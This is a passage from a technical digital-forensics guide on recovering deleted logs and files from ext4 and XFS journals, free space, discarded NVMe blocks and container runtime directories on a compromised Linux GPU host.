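Real rates vary widely. On g17, training data probably goes to the XFS scratch disk and to shared storage, so the ext4 root disk would get relatively few writes. But starting containers can create thousands of small files there. Under a very heavy load, a single transaction can contain more than 5,000 blocks, and a 128 MB journal would then hold only about half a minute of changes.

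On the live host, the `info` files under /proc/fs/jbd2 give the average number of blocks per transaction since the file system was mounted. A developer quoted in Ts'o (2019), *Re: jbd2: add new "stats" proc file*, complains that the averages cover this whole period. The commit times in the file-system journal are a better guide because they show how far back the surviving transactions go.

The file-system journal continues to change while the investigators work. At the assumed rate, a 1 GB journal would overwrite the directory copy from 01:50 at about 10:56 and the last inode copies from before the deletion at about 11:53. Capturing 2 TB of memory over a 1-gigabit network takes almost four and a half hours, so both would be gone before the capture finished. The investigators should therefore copy the file-system journal first. If the root partition is /dev/sda2, this command sends it to another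 machine:

`debugfs -R "cat <8>" /dev/sda2 | ssh analyst@workstation 'cat > g17-fsjournal.bin'`

Copying 1 GB at 1 gigabit per second takes less than ten seconds. The copy may contain an incomplete transaction where the kernel was writing, but older transactions should be intact, and `logdump -f` can read them from the copied file.

Making this copy early also protects the evidence from the investigators' own activity. Reading files can update their access times, and ext4 then writes the changed inode blocks to the file-system journal. Linux does not normally update the access time on every read, but a program that reads every file can still cause many updates. The inodes of 100,000 files fill at least 6,250 blocks, or about a fifth of a 128 MB journal.

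Older kernels leave gaps in the history because they return to the start of the file-system journal after every mount. A host that restarts often can therefore overwrite last night's transactions while month-old ones survive near the end. The /etc/passwd sample above fits this pattern, with copies from 22 and 23 May near the start, copies from 1 May further on and none in between. Zhang (2023), in *ext4, jbd2*, changed ext4 to continue from where it had stopped, so that developers could trace the causes of damaged file systems. Linux 6.5 includes the change (Ts'o, 2023, *ext4 updates for 6.5*). g17's kernel normally has it, but Debian 12's original kernel does not.

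Overwriting the descriptor block at the start of an old transaction can also make the rest of the transaction harder to use, because that block is usually the only record of where the copied blocks came from. Without it, `logdump` cannot match even an intact inode block to its location on the disk.

### Searching for inodes by their structure

Inode carving can still find such a block because it looks for data structured like an inode. Two older studies provide most of the published evidence on what remains to be found.

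Fairbanks (2012), in *An Analysis of Ext4 for Digital Forensics*, compared files before and after deletion. Ext4 cleared all the extent data in a deleted file's inode unless the file had an extent tree, in which case the inode's pointer to the tree block survived. Even if the tree block is now empty, the pointer gives the block number to look for in the file-system journal, where Fairbanks found that ext4 also stores copies of tree blocks. He also found old file names in unused parts of directories, though newer kernels erase these names. He left the question of how long such remnants last to later work.

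*AFEIC* (Dewald and Seufert, 2017) describes a carving tool and its tests on disk images with known contents. Inodes have no signature of their own, so the tool identifies them by checking several fields, including the file type, the order of the timestamps, the link count and the two-byte signature of the extent header. On a 16 GB image of an Ubuntu system, the link-count check alone accepted 47.6% of all positions on the disk, while the extent-header check accepted only 0.004%.

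The tool has a mode that restores names and directories from the regular inode tables, but this mode cannot recover deleted files. The other mode accepts inodes anywhere on the disk, including copies in the file-system journal, and recovers file contents without names. The best result from either mode in each test was:

| Disk image | What happened to it | Original files recovered |
|---|---|---|
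| 2.3 MB | Deletion of all files | All |
| 230 MB, 121 files | Deletion of all files, then copying of different files | 1 |
| 6 GB without a file-system journal | Deletion of all files | None |
| 230 MB, 121 files | Quick reformat as ext4 with the same settings | 118 |
| 230 MB, 121 files | Quick reformat as NTFS, a Windows file system | 121, some with damaged contents |
| 230 MB, 121 files | Full reformat, which overwrites every block | None |

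The tool recovers files well after quick reformatting because most inodes and their extents are still intact. Deleted files are harder to recover because ext4 clears their extents, so the tool depends on copies in the file-system journal. The image with new files is the closest to g17, which ran for almost seven hours after the clean-up. But under the default settings of the time, that image's journal would have been only about 4 MB, so recovering one file in 121 is a poor guide to what a 1 GB journal might contain.

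Dewald and Seufert report a scanning speed of about 30 seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a 1 TB disk would take more than eight hours, but scanning only a 1 GB file-system journal, where the useful inode copies are most likely to be, would take half a minute.

On current file systems, investigators can also test a carved inode with its checksum, which ext4 normally calculates from the file system's ID, the inode number and the inode's contents. If the inode of g17's deleted journal file turns up in a block without a descriptor, a matching checksum for number 393,261 would confirm which inode it is and that its contents are undamaged. Anyone with root can calculate the same checksum, so a match does not rule out forgery.

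## Recovering deleted files and names on XFS

g17 has an XFS scratch disk as well as its ext4 root disk. Red Hat distributions use XFS by default, as Pomeranz, in *XFS_DB FTW!*, notes, so on a Red Hat host /var/log is normally on XFS too. Deletion on XFS usually leaves most of the file's name and the list of its extents on the disk, which makes recovery more promising than on ext4. The tools are worse, though. The Sleuth Kit, a widely used free forensic package, did not support XFS as of version 4.14.0, according to Kobayashi (2025), in *Uncovering the Past*, so investigators have to do much of the work by hand.

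### Allocation groups, packed addresses and extents

XFS divides a disk into equally sized allocation groups, each with its own records of free space and inodes. Several processor cores can therefore write to different groups at once, which suits scratch disks where many training processes save large files in parallel.

The upper bits of a block number contain the group number, and the lower bits contain the position within the group. Inode numbers work the same way, with a few extra bits for the inode's position within its block.

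ext4 creates its inode tables when someone formats the disk, but XFS creates inodes on demand, normally 64 at a time. Each group has a tree that lists these chunks. Inodes can therefore be almost anywhere on the disk, but they are easy to recognise because each one starts with the letters IN. In the current format, version 5, an inode also contains its own number and the file system's ID.

A version 5 inode is normally 512 bytes long. The first 176 bytes contain the owner, size, times and other basic fields, and the other 336 bytes have room for 21 extents of 16 bytes each. Extended attributes, such as the security labels on Red Hat hosts, share this space and lower the limit. If a file has too many extents to fit, XFS moves the list to a tree of separate blocks and keeps only the root of the tree in the inode.

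### From a byte offset to a file name

Pomeranz shows how to find out which file a piece of text belongs to. He searches an image of a CentOS disk for the word "treasure" and finds it at byte 9,010,062,352. Dividing by 512 gives sector 17,597,778, and the text starts 16 bytes into that sector. He then enters these commands in xfs_db, the debugging program that comes with the XFS tools:

```
convert daddr 17597778 fsblock
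convert fsblock 3379370 agno
convert fsblock 3379370 agblock
blockget -n -s
fsblock 3379370
blockuse -n
```

The first command converts the sector to the packed block number 3,379,370. The next two split that into group 3 and block 233,642 within the group. `blockget` works out which file owns each block, which can take a lot of time and memory on a large disk. `blockuse` then shows that the chosen block belongs to inode 25,629,955, named usr/share/hwdata/oui.txt.

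The packed number combines the group number with the block's position within the group. On this disk, the lower 20 bits hold the position, so the packed number is 3 × 1,048,576 + 233,642 = 3,379,370. But the figures imply that each group has only 655,360 blocks, so the text is in block 3 × 655,360 + 233,642 = 2,199,722, counting from the start of the disk. An investigator who gave the packed number to dd would copy the wrong block or read past the end of the image.

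The same steps work for a fragment of log text. If g17 had run Red Hat Enterprise Linux, investigators could search its system disk for "Accepted publickey for svc-train" and convert the byte offset of each match to a block. If the image covered the whole disk, they would first subtract the partition's starting byte. The block might belong to a rotated log such as /var/log/secure-20260301, which they could open. If `blockuse` showed that the block was free, the text probably came from a deleted or truncated file, and they would have to look for the file that previously used the block.

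Files on XFS can also share blocks, for example after someone makes a space-saving copy. In that case, `blockuse` reports only one owner, according to Silicon Graphics' *XFS Algorithms & Data Structures* (2006), a format reference that XFS developers have since updated.

### What deletion changes on disk

XFS deletes a file in several steps:

1. It marks the name's space in the directory as free.
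2. It reduces the link count to zero, sets the inode's change time to the current time and adds the inode to a list of deleted files that are still in use.
3. Once no program has the file open, it frees the blocks and sets the inode's size and extent count to zero. The old extents stay in the inode.
4. It clears the inode's file type and permissions and makes the inode available to a new file.

ext4 on a current kernel erases both the name and the extents. The modification time also survives on XFS, whereas ext4 replaces it with the time of deletion. The xfs_db command `agi` shows each group's list of deleted files that programs still had open at a power cut, as long as nobody has mounted the disk normally since.

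The name usually survives because XFS overwrites only the first four bytes of its directory entry. If someone deleted Pomeranz's oui.txt, the start of its entry would change like this:

| State | Start of the directory entry |
|---|---|
| Before deletion | 00 00 00 00 01 87 15 03 07 6f 75 69 2e 74 78 74 |
| After deletion | ff ff 00 18 01 87 15 03 07 6f 75 69 2e 74 78 74 |

The bytes ff ff mark free space, and 00 18 gives its length, 24 bytes. If the space next to the entry was already free, XFS merges the two free spaces, and these bytes may differ. The rest of the inode number, 01 87 15 03, is still 25,629,955 in decimal, and the last seven bytes still spell "oui.txt".

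On a small disk, the lost half of the inode number contained only zeros. With 512-byte inodes, inode numbers are large enough to use that half only on disks of more than about 2 TB. On an 8 TB scratch disk, about four inodes could match a damaged entry, and their timestamps may show which one is right.

Deleted names are less likely to survive in small directories. XFS stores a short list of names inside the directory's own inode and closes the gap when it removes one, so the names that follow overwrite it. It stores a larger directory's names in separate blocks. If the directory shrinks enough to fit in the inode again, XFS copies only the current names there, as the kernel code in OpenBMC's *xfs_dir2_sf.c* shows, and the deleted names may remain in the freed block.

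### Finding the former owner of a free block

Suppose that block 3,379,370 in Pomeranz's example had been free, and that a deleted inode contained these 16 bytes at position 176, where its extents begin:

`00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 06 72 14 00 00 10`

The parts of an XFS extent do not line up with whole bytes, so investigators normally decode it with a script:

| Part | Size | Value here |
|---|---|---|
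| Reserved but not yet written | 1 bit | No |
| Position in the file | 54 bits | Block 0 |
| Starting block, as a packed number | 52 bits | 3,379,360 |
| Length | 21 bits | 16 blocks |

This extent covers blocks 3,379,360 to 3,379,375, so the text was in the file's eleventh block. An examiner can then use the inode number to find the directory entry that holds the file's name. The inode's change time shows when the file was deleted.

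As on ext4, another file may have used the block since the deletion, so investigators should check whether the recovered text fits the file's name and dates.

Truncating a log should leave its old extent records behind in the same way, because XFS writes only the extents that a file currently has. When the emptied log grows again, the record of its new extent overwrites the first old record. A log that had only one extent would then lose its block list, but the later records of a more fragmented log might survive.

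### What the XFS journal contains

XFS documentation calls the file-system journal "the log", although it has nothing to do with text logs. ext4 copies whole blocks, but XFS usually records only the parts that changed:

| Change | Copied by ext4 | Copied by XFS |
|---|---|---|
| An inode gets a new timestamp | A block of 16 inodes | That inode's basic fields |
| A file gets a new extent | A block of 16 inodes | The inode's basic fields and its extents |
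| A name leaves a small directory | The directory's block | The inode's basic fields and the remaining names |
| A name leaves a larger directory | The directory's block | The 128-byte pieces that changed |

A basic inode update takes about 256 bytes on XFS, a sixteenth of an ext4 block, so a journal of the same size can cover a longer period. But XFS doesn't make accidental copies of neighbouring inodes. An update that changed only a timestamp also doesn't contain the file's extents, so investigators need an update from when the file last gained or lost blocks.

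The 128-byte pieces are useful for recovering deleted names. When XFS marks a directory entry as free, it records the piece that contains the marker, and that piece often contains the deleted name too.

XFS may also record the blocks that a deletion frees. It splits large operations into stages and records an extent's start and length before returning the extent to free space. According to Oracle, however, neither step appears in the journal if XFS finishes freeing the extent before its next journal write. The records of freed extents lack the inode number, so investigators have to match them with nearby inode updates.

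The command `xfs_logprint -f /evidence/scratch.img` prints the journal from an image. In Silicon Graphics' example, one update describes a regular file of 4,624 bytes with one extent, last modified at 16:58:25 UTC on 4 November 2015. Another, from seven seconds later, describes an empty file with no extents and a link count of one. A just-emptied log would look much the same, whereas a deleted file would have a link count of zero. The second file is probably new, because its access time is identical to its modification time, and emptying an old file does not normally change its access time.

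Searching the raw journal for text can miss matches because XFS replaces the first four bytes of every 512-byte sector with a counter and keeps the original bytes in a header. This breaks up any name that crosses the start of a sector, but xfs_logprint puts it back together. Searching for timestamps is also harder on newer XFS file systems, which count nanoseconds from December 1901 instead of seconds from 1970.

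The counter helps put changes in order. It increases each time XFS returns to the start of the journal, and together with the position in the journal it forms a sequence number. Version 5 inodes and directory blocks contain the sequence number of their last recorded change. Suppose a file on g17's scratch disk has timestamps from January but a sequence number between those of two files that changed at 02:14 and 02:41. Its inode must have changed between those times, and someone may have forged its timestamps.

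### How far back the journal goes

Finished changes stay readable in the XFS journal for a while, as they do on ext4. A reply to a forensic researcher on the XFS mailing list, in *Hello, I have a question about XFS File System*, describes the journal as holding only unfinished changes for crash recovery, which is its purpose but leaves out the finished changes still in it.

By default, the XFS journal takes up about 1/2,048 of the file system, up to roughly 2 GB. Records from the start of g17's container at 02:14 would survive in a 2 GB journal until 09:30 only if XFS wrote less than about 76 KB per second to the journal on average, or about 300 basic inode updates per second. Saving a few large checkpoints to the disk would stay well below this rate, but jobs that constantly create and delete small files could exceed it.

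Short-lived files may be missing from the journal, even on a disk with few writes. XFS collects changes in memory, normally for up to 30 seconds, and writes only the latest state of each inode to the journal, so a script that existed for ten seconds might leave little or nothing there.

Investigators should copy the XFS journal before the lengthy memory capture, as on ext4. The superblock, the summary at the start of the file system, stores the location of the journal's first block as a single number that combines a group and a block within it. *Analyse Journal of XFS Filesystem for Assisting in Event Reconstruction* (Lu, 2020) gives an example in which this number stands for block 4 of group 2, and each group has 64,000 blocks of 4,096 bytes. The journal therefore starts at byte (2 × 64,000 + 4) × 4,096 = 524,304,384. The superblock also gives the journal's length, so investigators can use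 dd to copy exactly that area to another machine.

### What xfs_undelete can recover

xfs_undelete is a free program that automates the search for deleted inodes. ianka, in *xfs_undelete*, explains that it goes through each group's inode tree and looks for the letters IN followed by two zero bytes, which is how an inode starts after XFS has cleared its type and permissions. It then reads the leftover extents and copies the blocks they describe to another disk.

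This command recovers files deleted from a copy of g17's scratch disk between the login and shortly after the clean-up:

`TZ=UTC xfs_undelete -i "" -t "2026-03-03 02:10..2026-03-03 02:50" -o /evidence/out /dev/loop0`

The option `-i ""` stops the program from skipping files whose type it can't identify, which could include checkpoints. Investigators should run the program on a copy because it remounts the source read-only by default, which could disrupt a live host.

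Each recovered file's name combines its deletion time, its inode number and a guessed extension. If the directory entry survives, an examiner can use the inode number to match the original name to the recovered file, although ianka considers the original name impossible to recover.

The exact length is also gone, so the program copies whole blocks. A 10,000-byte file comes back as 12,288 bytes, usually with zeros at the end, and its checksum won't match the original's. By default, the program removes these zeros from text files.

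Highly fragmented files can't be recovered this way because their extents were in a separate tree. Investigators can instead search free space for old blocks from that tree, which start with BMA3 in the version 5 format and contain the file's inode number. File size is also a limit, since an extent can cover at most about 8.6 GB and 21 of them cover about 180 GB. A single 2 TB checkpoint file would be far too large, but training programs often split checkpoints into many smaller files.

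xfs_undelete also misses several kinds of file that investigators may be able to find by hand:

- **Files whose inode XFS has reused.** Some of the old extents may remain after those of the new file.
- **Files from an empty inode chunk.** When all 64 inodes in a chunk are unused, XFS normally returns the chunk to free space and removes it from the tree. The old inodes may still be on the disk, and a search for the letters IN can find them.
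- **Truncated files.** They still have a type and permissions, so the program does not treat them as deleted.

Even when a recovery program finds a freed inode, it has to guess part of what the inode contained. While writing a recovery tool, Monteiro de Carvalho (2014, *Recovery of deleted files/directories*) found that XFS had overwritten the size, the field that distinguishes files from directories, and the field that shows how the inode stores its extents. Brian Foster warned in a reply on the XFS mailing list that nobody can generally rely on the contents of a freed inode.

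### Published tests of XFS recovery

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Ext4 and XFS File System Forensic Framework Based on TSK*, report one of the few tests with recovery rates. They put 25 files in each of four formats on XFS disks of 1 GB and 100 GB, deleted 48 of the 100 files, and ran their own program and two commercial ones. The figures show how many files each program produced before and after the deletion:

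| Program | 1 GB disk | 100 GB disk | Files with matching checksums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' program | 100, then 52 | 100, then 52 | All |
| UFS Explorer | 100, then 52 | 100, then 52 | None |
| R-Studio | 94, then 94 | 97, then 91 | None |

Kim and colleagues report a 52% recovery rate after deletion, but 52 files were never deleted, so their program appears to have recovered none of the 48 that were. They conclude that XFS sets all of a deleted file's metadata to zero, which conflicts with both Pomeranz's findings and how xfs_undelete works. A likely explanation is that their program relies on the size and extent count, which XFS does set to zero, and does not look for leftover extents. They also acknowledge that it does not use the XFS journal.

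R-Studio's results suggest that more was recoverable. After the deletion, it produced 94 files from the smaller disk. If these were all different files, at least 42 of them had been deleted. None had the right name or checksum, but the checksums were also wrong before the deletion, so the checksum mismatch is poor evidence about the effects of deletion.

Lu tested whether the journal can reveal past events, but did not try to recover file contents. A script created ten files and directories on a 1 GB disk image, renamed two directories and deleted two special files that had no contents. Lu's program compared inode updates in the journal with the directories' lists of names. It identified both deletions by name and placed the files under the renamed directories. Deleting sockets and symbolic links sometimes left no usable record. The test is encouraging for recovering names, but nothing else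 was using the disk, so it does not show how long such records last on a busy host.

Kobayashi notes that Lu's program handles only small directories, which makes it impractical for a full disk. He presents FJTA, an open-source program that builds a timeline of file activity from ext4 and XFS journals and looks for forged timestamps. It could save investigators much of the work of reading xfs_logprint's output, although a timeline does not recover deleted files.

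Parent pointers, a newer XFS feature, could make names easier to recover. Kernel documentation merged by Chandan Babu R in 2024 describes how they use each file's extended attributes to identify its entry in the parent directory. Deleting the file also removes the pointer, but an older copy may remain in the journal. g17's scratch disk cannot have this feature because g17 runs Linux 6.8, which is too old.

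## Searching free space for log text, and when the drive has erased it

If no copy of a log's inode survives, nothing on the disk links its old blocks together. The text may still be there, and investigators can search for it directly. Whether they find anything on g17 depends largely on whether Linux has told the drive to discard those blocks.

### Extracting and searching the free blocks

The Sleuth Kit's command blkls copies the free blocks of an ext4 image into one file:

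`blkls /evidence/root.img > /evidence/free.raw`

Searching only the free blocks that blkls extracts leaves out existing logs, which could otherwise produce thousands of irrelevant matches. It also misses a deleted auth.log that rsyslog still had open when the power was cut, because the file's blocks are not yet free. On XFS, which blkls can't read, investigators can search the whole image and check each match with xfs_db.

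*Bring Out Your Dead* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001) describes the same approach of searching the raw disk for lines that begin with a certain date, then narrowing the search to free blocks. Large files are usually hard to rebuild this way, but logs are easier because their lines are regular.

Good search terms include dates, host names, process names and fixed phrases. Ubuntu 24.04 normally starts a log line with a full date, such as 2026-03-03T02:10:00, while older releases write "Mar  3 02:10:00" without a year. The text `audit(177250` matches every audit record from 01:06 to 03:53 UTC on the night of the intrusion.

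This command looks for SSH logins by svc-train:

`strings -a -t d /evidence/free.raw | grep 'publickey for svc-train'`

It might return these lines, shown here without their endings:

```
 734003512 2026-03-03T02:10:00.418207+00:00 g17 sshd[31790]: Accepted publickey for svc-train
1288490327 Mar  3 02:10:41 g17 sshd[9127]: Accepted publickey for svc-train
2516582774 2026-03-03T02:10:02.377415+00:00 g22 sshd[20418]: Accepted publickey for svc-train
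3019898940 MESSAGE=Accepted publickey for svc-train
4194304611 grep -c 'Accepted publickey for svc-train' /var/log/auth.log
```

Only the first line is clearly the login from the intrusion. The second has the old date format, so it probably comes from an earlier year, before an upgrade. The third comes from another host, perhaps from a log that someone copied to g17. The last is part of a script. The MESSAGE line comes from a systemd journal file and could be a second record of the same login, but investigators need the matching journal entry to date it.

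Each line starts with its byte position in the extract. Dividing 734,003,512 by 4,096 gives block 179,200, and `blkcalc -u 179200 /evidence/root.img` converts that to the block's place on the original disk.

### Joining the fragments

A block holds about 34 log lines of 120 bytes each, and the last line usually runs over into the next block. Investigators first read the blocks on either side of a search hit, since ext4 keeps a file's blocks together when it can. They then sort the remaining blocks by their first complete timestamp and look for pairs in which one block continues the other's unfinished line.

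Barradas (2025) points out in *Deleted File Recovery and File Carving* that files that grow by appending are especially likely to fragment, and logs grow this way. Plain text also has no internal structure that a program could use to check whether two fragments belong together. Two blocks with lines from 02:12 may match by time but come from different logs, such as auth.log and syslog. Process names help separate them, because auth.log contains mostly messages from sshd, sudo and PAM.

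If an intruder replaced a log with an edited copy, lines found in free space but missing from the current file are probably the ones the intruder removed.

### Compressed logs and login records

Ubuntu normally leaves the newest rotated text log uncompressed and compresses older ones with gzip. A plain text search can't find anything in the compressed logs, so investigators can search for the bytes 1f 8b 08, which begin a gzip file, and try to decompress what follows. On g17 the compressed logs would predate the intrusion, but they could show whether svc-train often logged in from the same host at night.

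Decompression must start at the beginning of a file, so usually only the first half of a damaged file is readable. A complete file ends with a checksum, which lets investigators confirm that they have joined the right blocks. Forensics Wiki's *Bulk extractor* reports that free space contains a significant amount of compressed data that most forensic tools miss. The program it describes, bulk_extractor, scans raw disk images without relying on the file system.

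wtmp records have no signature, but their layout is fixed. On x86-64, a record of the 02:10 login starts with the bytes 07 00 00 00 and has "svc-train" at byte 44 and the time at byte 340. Investigators can search for the name and check the other fields at their known distances. Records of 384 bytes don't fit evenly into 4,096-byte blocks, so the first complete record in a block starts at byte 0, 128 or 256. A scanner by 4n6ist, in *Bulk Extractor with Record Carving*, automates the search, and Garfinkel (2021) lists a utmp scanner among the additions to the main program in 2019.

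### What discard does on an NVMe drive

NVMe drives are solid-state drives that connect directly to a server's PCI Express bus. When Linux discards a deleted log's blocks, it sends the drive a Dataset Management command that lists those blocks, with the Deallocate bit set, according to Rossmann Group's *What TRIM does and why it destroys data*. The drive keeps a map from block numbers to flash cells, and it can drop the listed blocks from that map immediately. It then usually returns zeros for those blocks without reading the cells.

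The old text may stay in the cells until the drive erases them for reuse, but ordinary software can no longer reach it. According to *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics* (Afonin, 2025), a write blocker, which prevents an investigator's computer from changing a disk, does not help once the discard has happened.

Drives differ in what they return when a discarded block is read. On NVMe drives, the DLFEAT field describes this behaviour, and `nvme id-ns -H` prints the field. Investigators can also test a spare drive of the same model by writing known text, discarding the block and reading it again. Afonin recommends repeating the test through the write blocker, because some write blockers stop ordinary writes but let discards through.

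### Continuous discard and the weekly job

Linux can discard blocks continuously or in batches. With the mount option `discard`, the file system discards blocks shortly after it frees them. The program `fstrim` discards all the free space in a file system at once, usually as a weekly job. Red Hat's *Discarding unused blocks* recommends batch discard for most systems.

Continuous discard affects only blocks freed while the option is on, so logs deleted earlier may survive. A single fstrim run normally discards their blocks too.

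| System | Weekly job by default | Continuous discard on the root disk by default |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, from the server installer | On | Normally off |
| Ubuntu cloud images, 21.04 and later | On | On |
| Debian 11 and later | On for new installations, but not for upgrades from Debian 10 or earlier | Normally off |
| Fedora 32 and later | On | Normally off |
| openSUSE | On | Normally off |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | Off until an administrator enables it | Normally off |

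Ubuntu's installer and its cloud images can set different mount options. Krauser reported in *Ensure default fstab options are sane and consistent across all images* that the options were inconsistent across Ubuntu's images, and a change in March 2021 added `discard` to the cloud images. If g17 started from a cloud image with this change, it has continuous discard even if its administrator never chose it.

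Debian's *Periodic fstrim for SSD disks* gives the command to turn on the weekly fstrim job after an old upgrade. According to Fedora's *Storage*, the job covers only mounted file systems listed in /etc/fstab, so it may skip a scratch disk that another program mounts.

By default, the job is due at midnight on Monday, with a random delay of up to 100 minutes. Debian's *fstrim.timer* also makes systemd run a missed job after the next boot, so booting an old host to examine it could wipe its free space. On a disk image, the modification time of `/var/lib/systemd/timers/stamp-fstrim.timer` normally shows when the job last ran.

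### The chances on g17

Suppose the root disk had 300 GB free at 02:47, and new data filled 6 GB of that by 09:30. If ext4 spread the new data evenly, each block of the old auth.log would have a 98% chance of surviving (1 − 6/300).

Ext4 tends to place new files near others in the same directory, so new logs are more likely to overwrite deleted ones than their size suggests. If the area around /var/log had 80 MB free and new logs took up 20 MB of it, a deleted log block there would have a 75% chance of surviving.

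Suppose also that the administrator had moved the weekly job from Monday to early Thursday, two days after the intrusion. If writing continued at the same rate and always used fresh blocks, the chances for one block would be:

| Setting | Tuesday, 09:30 | Thursday, 09:30, if the host keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous discard | Almost none | Almost none |
| Weekly job early on Thursday | 75% to 98% | Almost none |
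| No discard | 75% to 98% | 0% to 84% |

The line about the 02:10 login probably fits in one block, so it is much more likely to survive intact than a whole log of 50 blocks. If each block independently has a 98% chance of surviving, the whole log has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰), although real losses tend to cluster.

With continuous discard, the best chance of recovering log text is from an auth.log that was deleted while rsyslog still had it open, because ext4 does not discard the file's blocks until it finishes the deletion. Mounting the original disk normally would finish the deletion and could discard the text within seconds.

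### RAID, encryption and virtual disks

RAID combines several disks into one device. Red Hat notes that fstrim does not work on a combined device if any member disk does not support discard. RAID 5 and 6, which store parity data for rebuilding a failed disk, also need drives that reliably return zeros after a discard. Linux normally leaves discard off for software RAID 5 and 6, so deleted logs can survive there even if the weekly fstrim job is on.

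Lecture notes from Duke University advise reassembling a RAID set from the configuration stored on its disks. Investigators should do this before they search, because many RAID types split files into chunks across several disks.

Linux disk encryption blocks discards unless someone allows them, partly because they reveal which blocks are free, but Fedora allows them. When investigators unlock an encrypted disk, the discarded areas look like random data because decryption scrambles the zeros that the drive returns.

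A thin-provisioned volume takes space from a shared pool only as programs write to it, and a discard returns unused space to the pool. The discarded areas of the volume then read as zeros, but the old log text may remain in the pool's free space if the discard did not reach the drives. Investigators should image the disks under the pool as well as the volume.

Cloud customers normally can't reach the physical drives behind a volume. A snapshot from before 02:47 would be more useful than free space anyway, because it would contain the logs as ordinary files.

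### Swap and checkpoint writes

Swap may still contain useful text after a discard has emptied the free space. fstrim works only on mounted file systems, so it does not touch a swap partition, and it skips a swap file because the file's blocks are in use. Linux can discard swap space separately, but normally does so only if an administrator enables it.

Swap can hold commands from a shell's memory, messages waiting in rsyslog, and files from /dev/shm. It does not normally hold cached pages of auth.log, because Linux can read those from the disk again. Investigators can search swap for the same terms they use on free space, but neighbouring pages may come from different programs. Many Kubernetes hosts have no swap, and a host with 2 TB of memory may hardly use it.

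Checkpoints saved to the same disk as deleted logs are more likely to overwrite them than ordinary activity is. Suppose a job saved a 100 GB checkpoint every hour and deleted the previous one, and each save overwrote a random third of 300 GB of free space. After six saves, a block of deleted log text would have about a 9% chance of surviving, or (2/3)⁶. Checkpoints won't overwrite deleted logs on g17's system disk if its jobs write them only to the scratch disk and shared storage.

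Even filling a disk may not overwrite all the deleted data on it. In *One Big File Is Not Enough*, Garfinkel and Malan filled a 488 MB device with a single file and found that up to 60 MB of the device kept its old contents. On ext2, an ancestor of ext4, hundreds of deleted files survived intact, and XFS gave similar results. The exact figures from this 2006 test may not apply to current kernels, but ext4 still reserves 5% of its blocks for root by default, so an ordinary user can't fill the whole disk.

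### How much deleted data tests have recovered

Carving has limited success even without discard. In *Comparing Open-Source File Recovery Techniques on ext4*, Soliman (2025) deleted a fifth of the files on ext4 images of up to 50 GB. The Sleuth Kit recovered none of them, and the carving program PhotoRec recovered exact copies of about 4% to 12%. Two tables in the report give different counts, but the difference doesn't change that range. The test counted only perfect copies, which is too strict for logs because a partial auth.log could still contain the login that investigators need.

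Most measurements of solid-state drives are old or involve other kinds of drive. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) covers 16 disks. Nearly all the data was recoverable without discard. With discard, the recoverable share depended on the controller's manufacturer and was at most 27% of blocks.

*Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs* (Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah, 2026) reports a newer test on SATA and mSATA drives with NTFS. Of 88 deleted files, Foremost recovered 46 and Autopsy recovered 81, or 92%. I would not expect a rate that high after a completed discard, so these results are probably a better guide to the programs than to the effect of discard.

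Neither study applies well to g17 if it has NVMe drives. Nikkel (2016) notes that the NVMe command set is incompatible with the older ones. Afonin says that a modern NVMe drive can discard 2 TB in seconds, but gives no measurements. Published tests of deleted logs on recent NVMe server drives with ext4 or XFS are scarce, so the "almost none" for g17 in the table is based mainly on how discard works and on practitioners' experience.

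A laboratory can sometimes recover text after a discard. ACE Lab's *PC-3000 SSD. Beyond TRIM* shows deleted files recovered from an Apacer M.2 SATA drive. The company, which sells the equipment, bypassed the drive's normal firmware and used older versions of its block map. It says the procedure is the same for NVMe drives, but it doesn't give a success rate or say how long after the deletion the recovery began.

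The longer a drive stays powered on, the lower the chance of recovering log text. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* warns that a drive can erase discarded cells by itself, even behind a write blocker. If the case might justify laboratory work, investigators should leave the drive unpowered after the power cut and ask the laboratory before imaging it. Afonin considers laboratory work rarely worth the effort for files that someone simply deleted, and recommends imaging the drive immediately in those cases.

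## What container runtimes and job schedulers leave on the host

The intruder removed g17's container at 02:41, six minutes before clearing the logs. Removing a container deletes its settings, its output and every file it wrote to its own file system, but not the image it came from. Some of the deleted data may remain in free disk blocks, in unused parts of a database and in the memory of the Docker service.

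### Processes, mounts and layers

According to the French security company Synacktiv, a program called runc starts a container's processes from a JSON configuration file. In a small experiment, the SANS Internet Storm Center ran bash in a Docker container and then top from that shell, and both appeared in the host's process tree. While a container is running, `/proc/<pid>/cgroup` usually contains its ID, and `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo` lists its mounts.

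A container's files come from an image, a stack of read-only layers that many containers can share, and from a writable layer on top of it. When a program opens a file, the system searches the writable layer first and then each image layer from the top down until it finds the file, according to *The Cure is in the Cause* (2023). If a program changes a file from the image, the kernel first copies the file to the writable layer. If a program deletes one, the kernel puts a marker called a whiteout in the writable layer, and the original stays in the image. As long as the writable layer exists, investigators can read it as a list of what the container added, changed or deleted.

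Directories mounted from the host are an exception. On g17, the example command `docker run -d -v /data/ckpt:/ckpt train:v3` mounts the checkpoint directory this way. If a program copied a checkpoint from there to the container's /tmp, the copy would be in the writable layer, but if it sent the checkpoint straight over the network, the layer would contain none of it.

### What containerd, Docker and CRI-O store

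A container runtime downloads images and manages containers. Docker passes part of this work to containerd, another runtime, which Kubernetes can also use directly. CRI-O is a runtime made for Kubernetes.

| Runtime | On disk | In memory |
|---|---|---|
| containerd | /var/lib/containerd: compressed and unpacked image layers, writable layers, and a database called meta.db | /run/containerd: configuration, process ID and state of each running container |
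| Docker | /var/lib/docker/containers: each container's settings and output. /var/lib/docker/overlay2: image layers and writable layers | /run/docker and /run/containerd: state of running containers. The Docker service's own memory: recent events |
| CRI-O | /var/lib/containers/storage: image layers, writable layers, and lists of images and containers | /run/containers and /run/crio: state of running containers |

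Since version 29, new Docker installations normally keep their layers in containerd's directory, but container settings and output stay in /var/lib/docker/containers. If someone used nerdctl, a command-line client for containerd, /var/lib/nerdctl may hold more data. The client manages that directory itself, according to containerd's documentation. These are the default paths, and administrators can change them.

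These directories may not be on the boot disk. Crusoe, a GPU cloud company, gives its virtual machines a 128 GB boot disk, and Jeong, in *How-To use ephemeral storage for Crusoe VM Worker Nodes on non-CMK Kubernetes*, describes using the local NVMe drives instead when large training jobs would fill it. Investigators who image only the boot disk of such a host could miss all of its containers.

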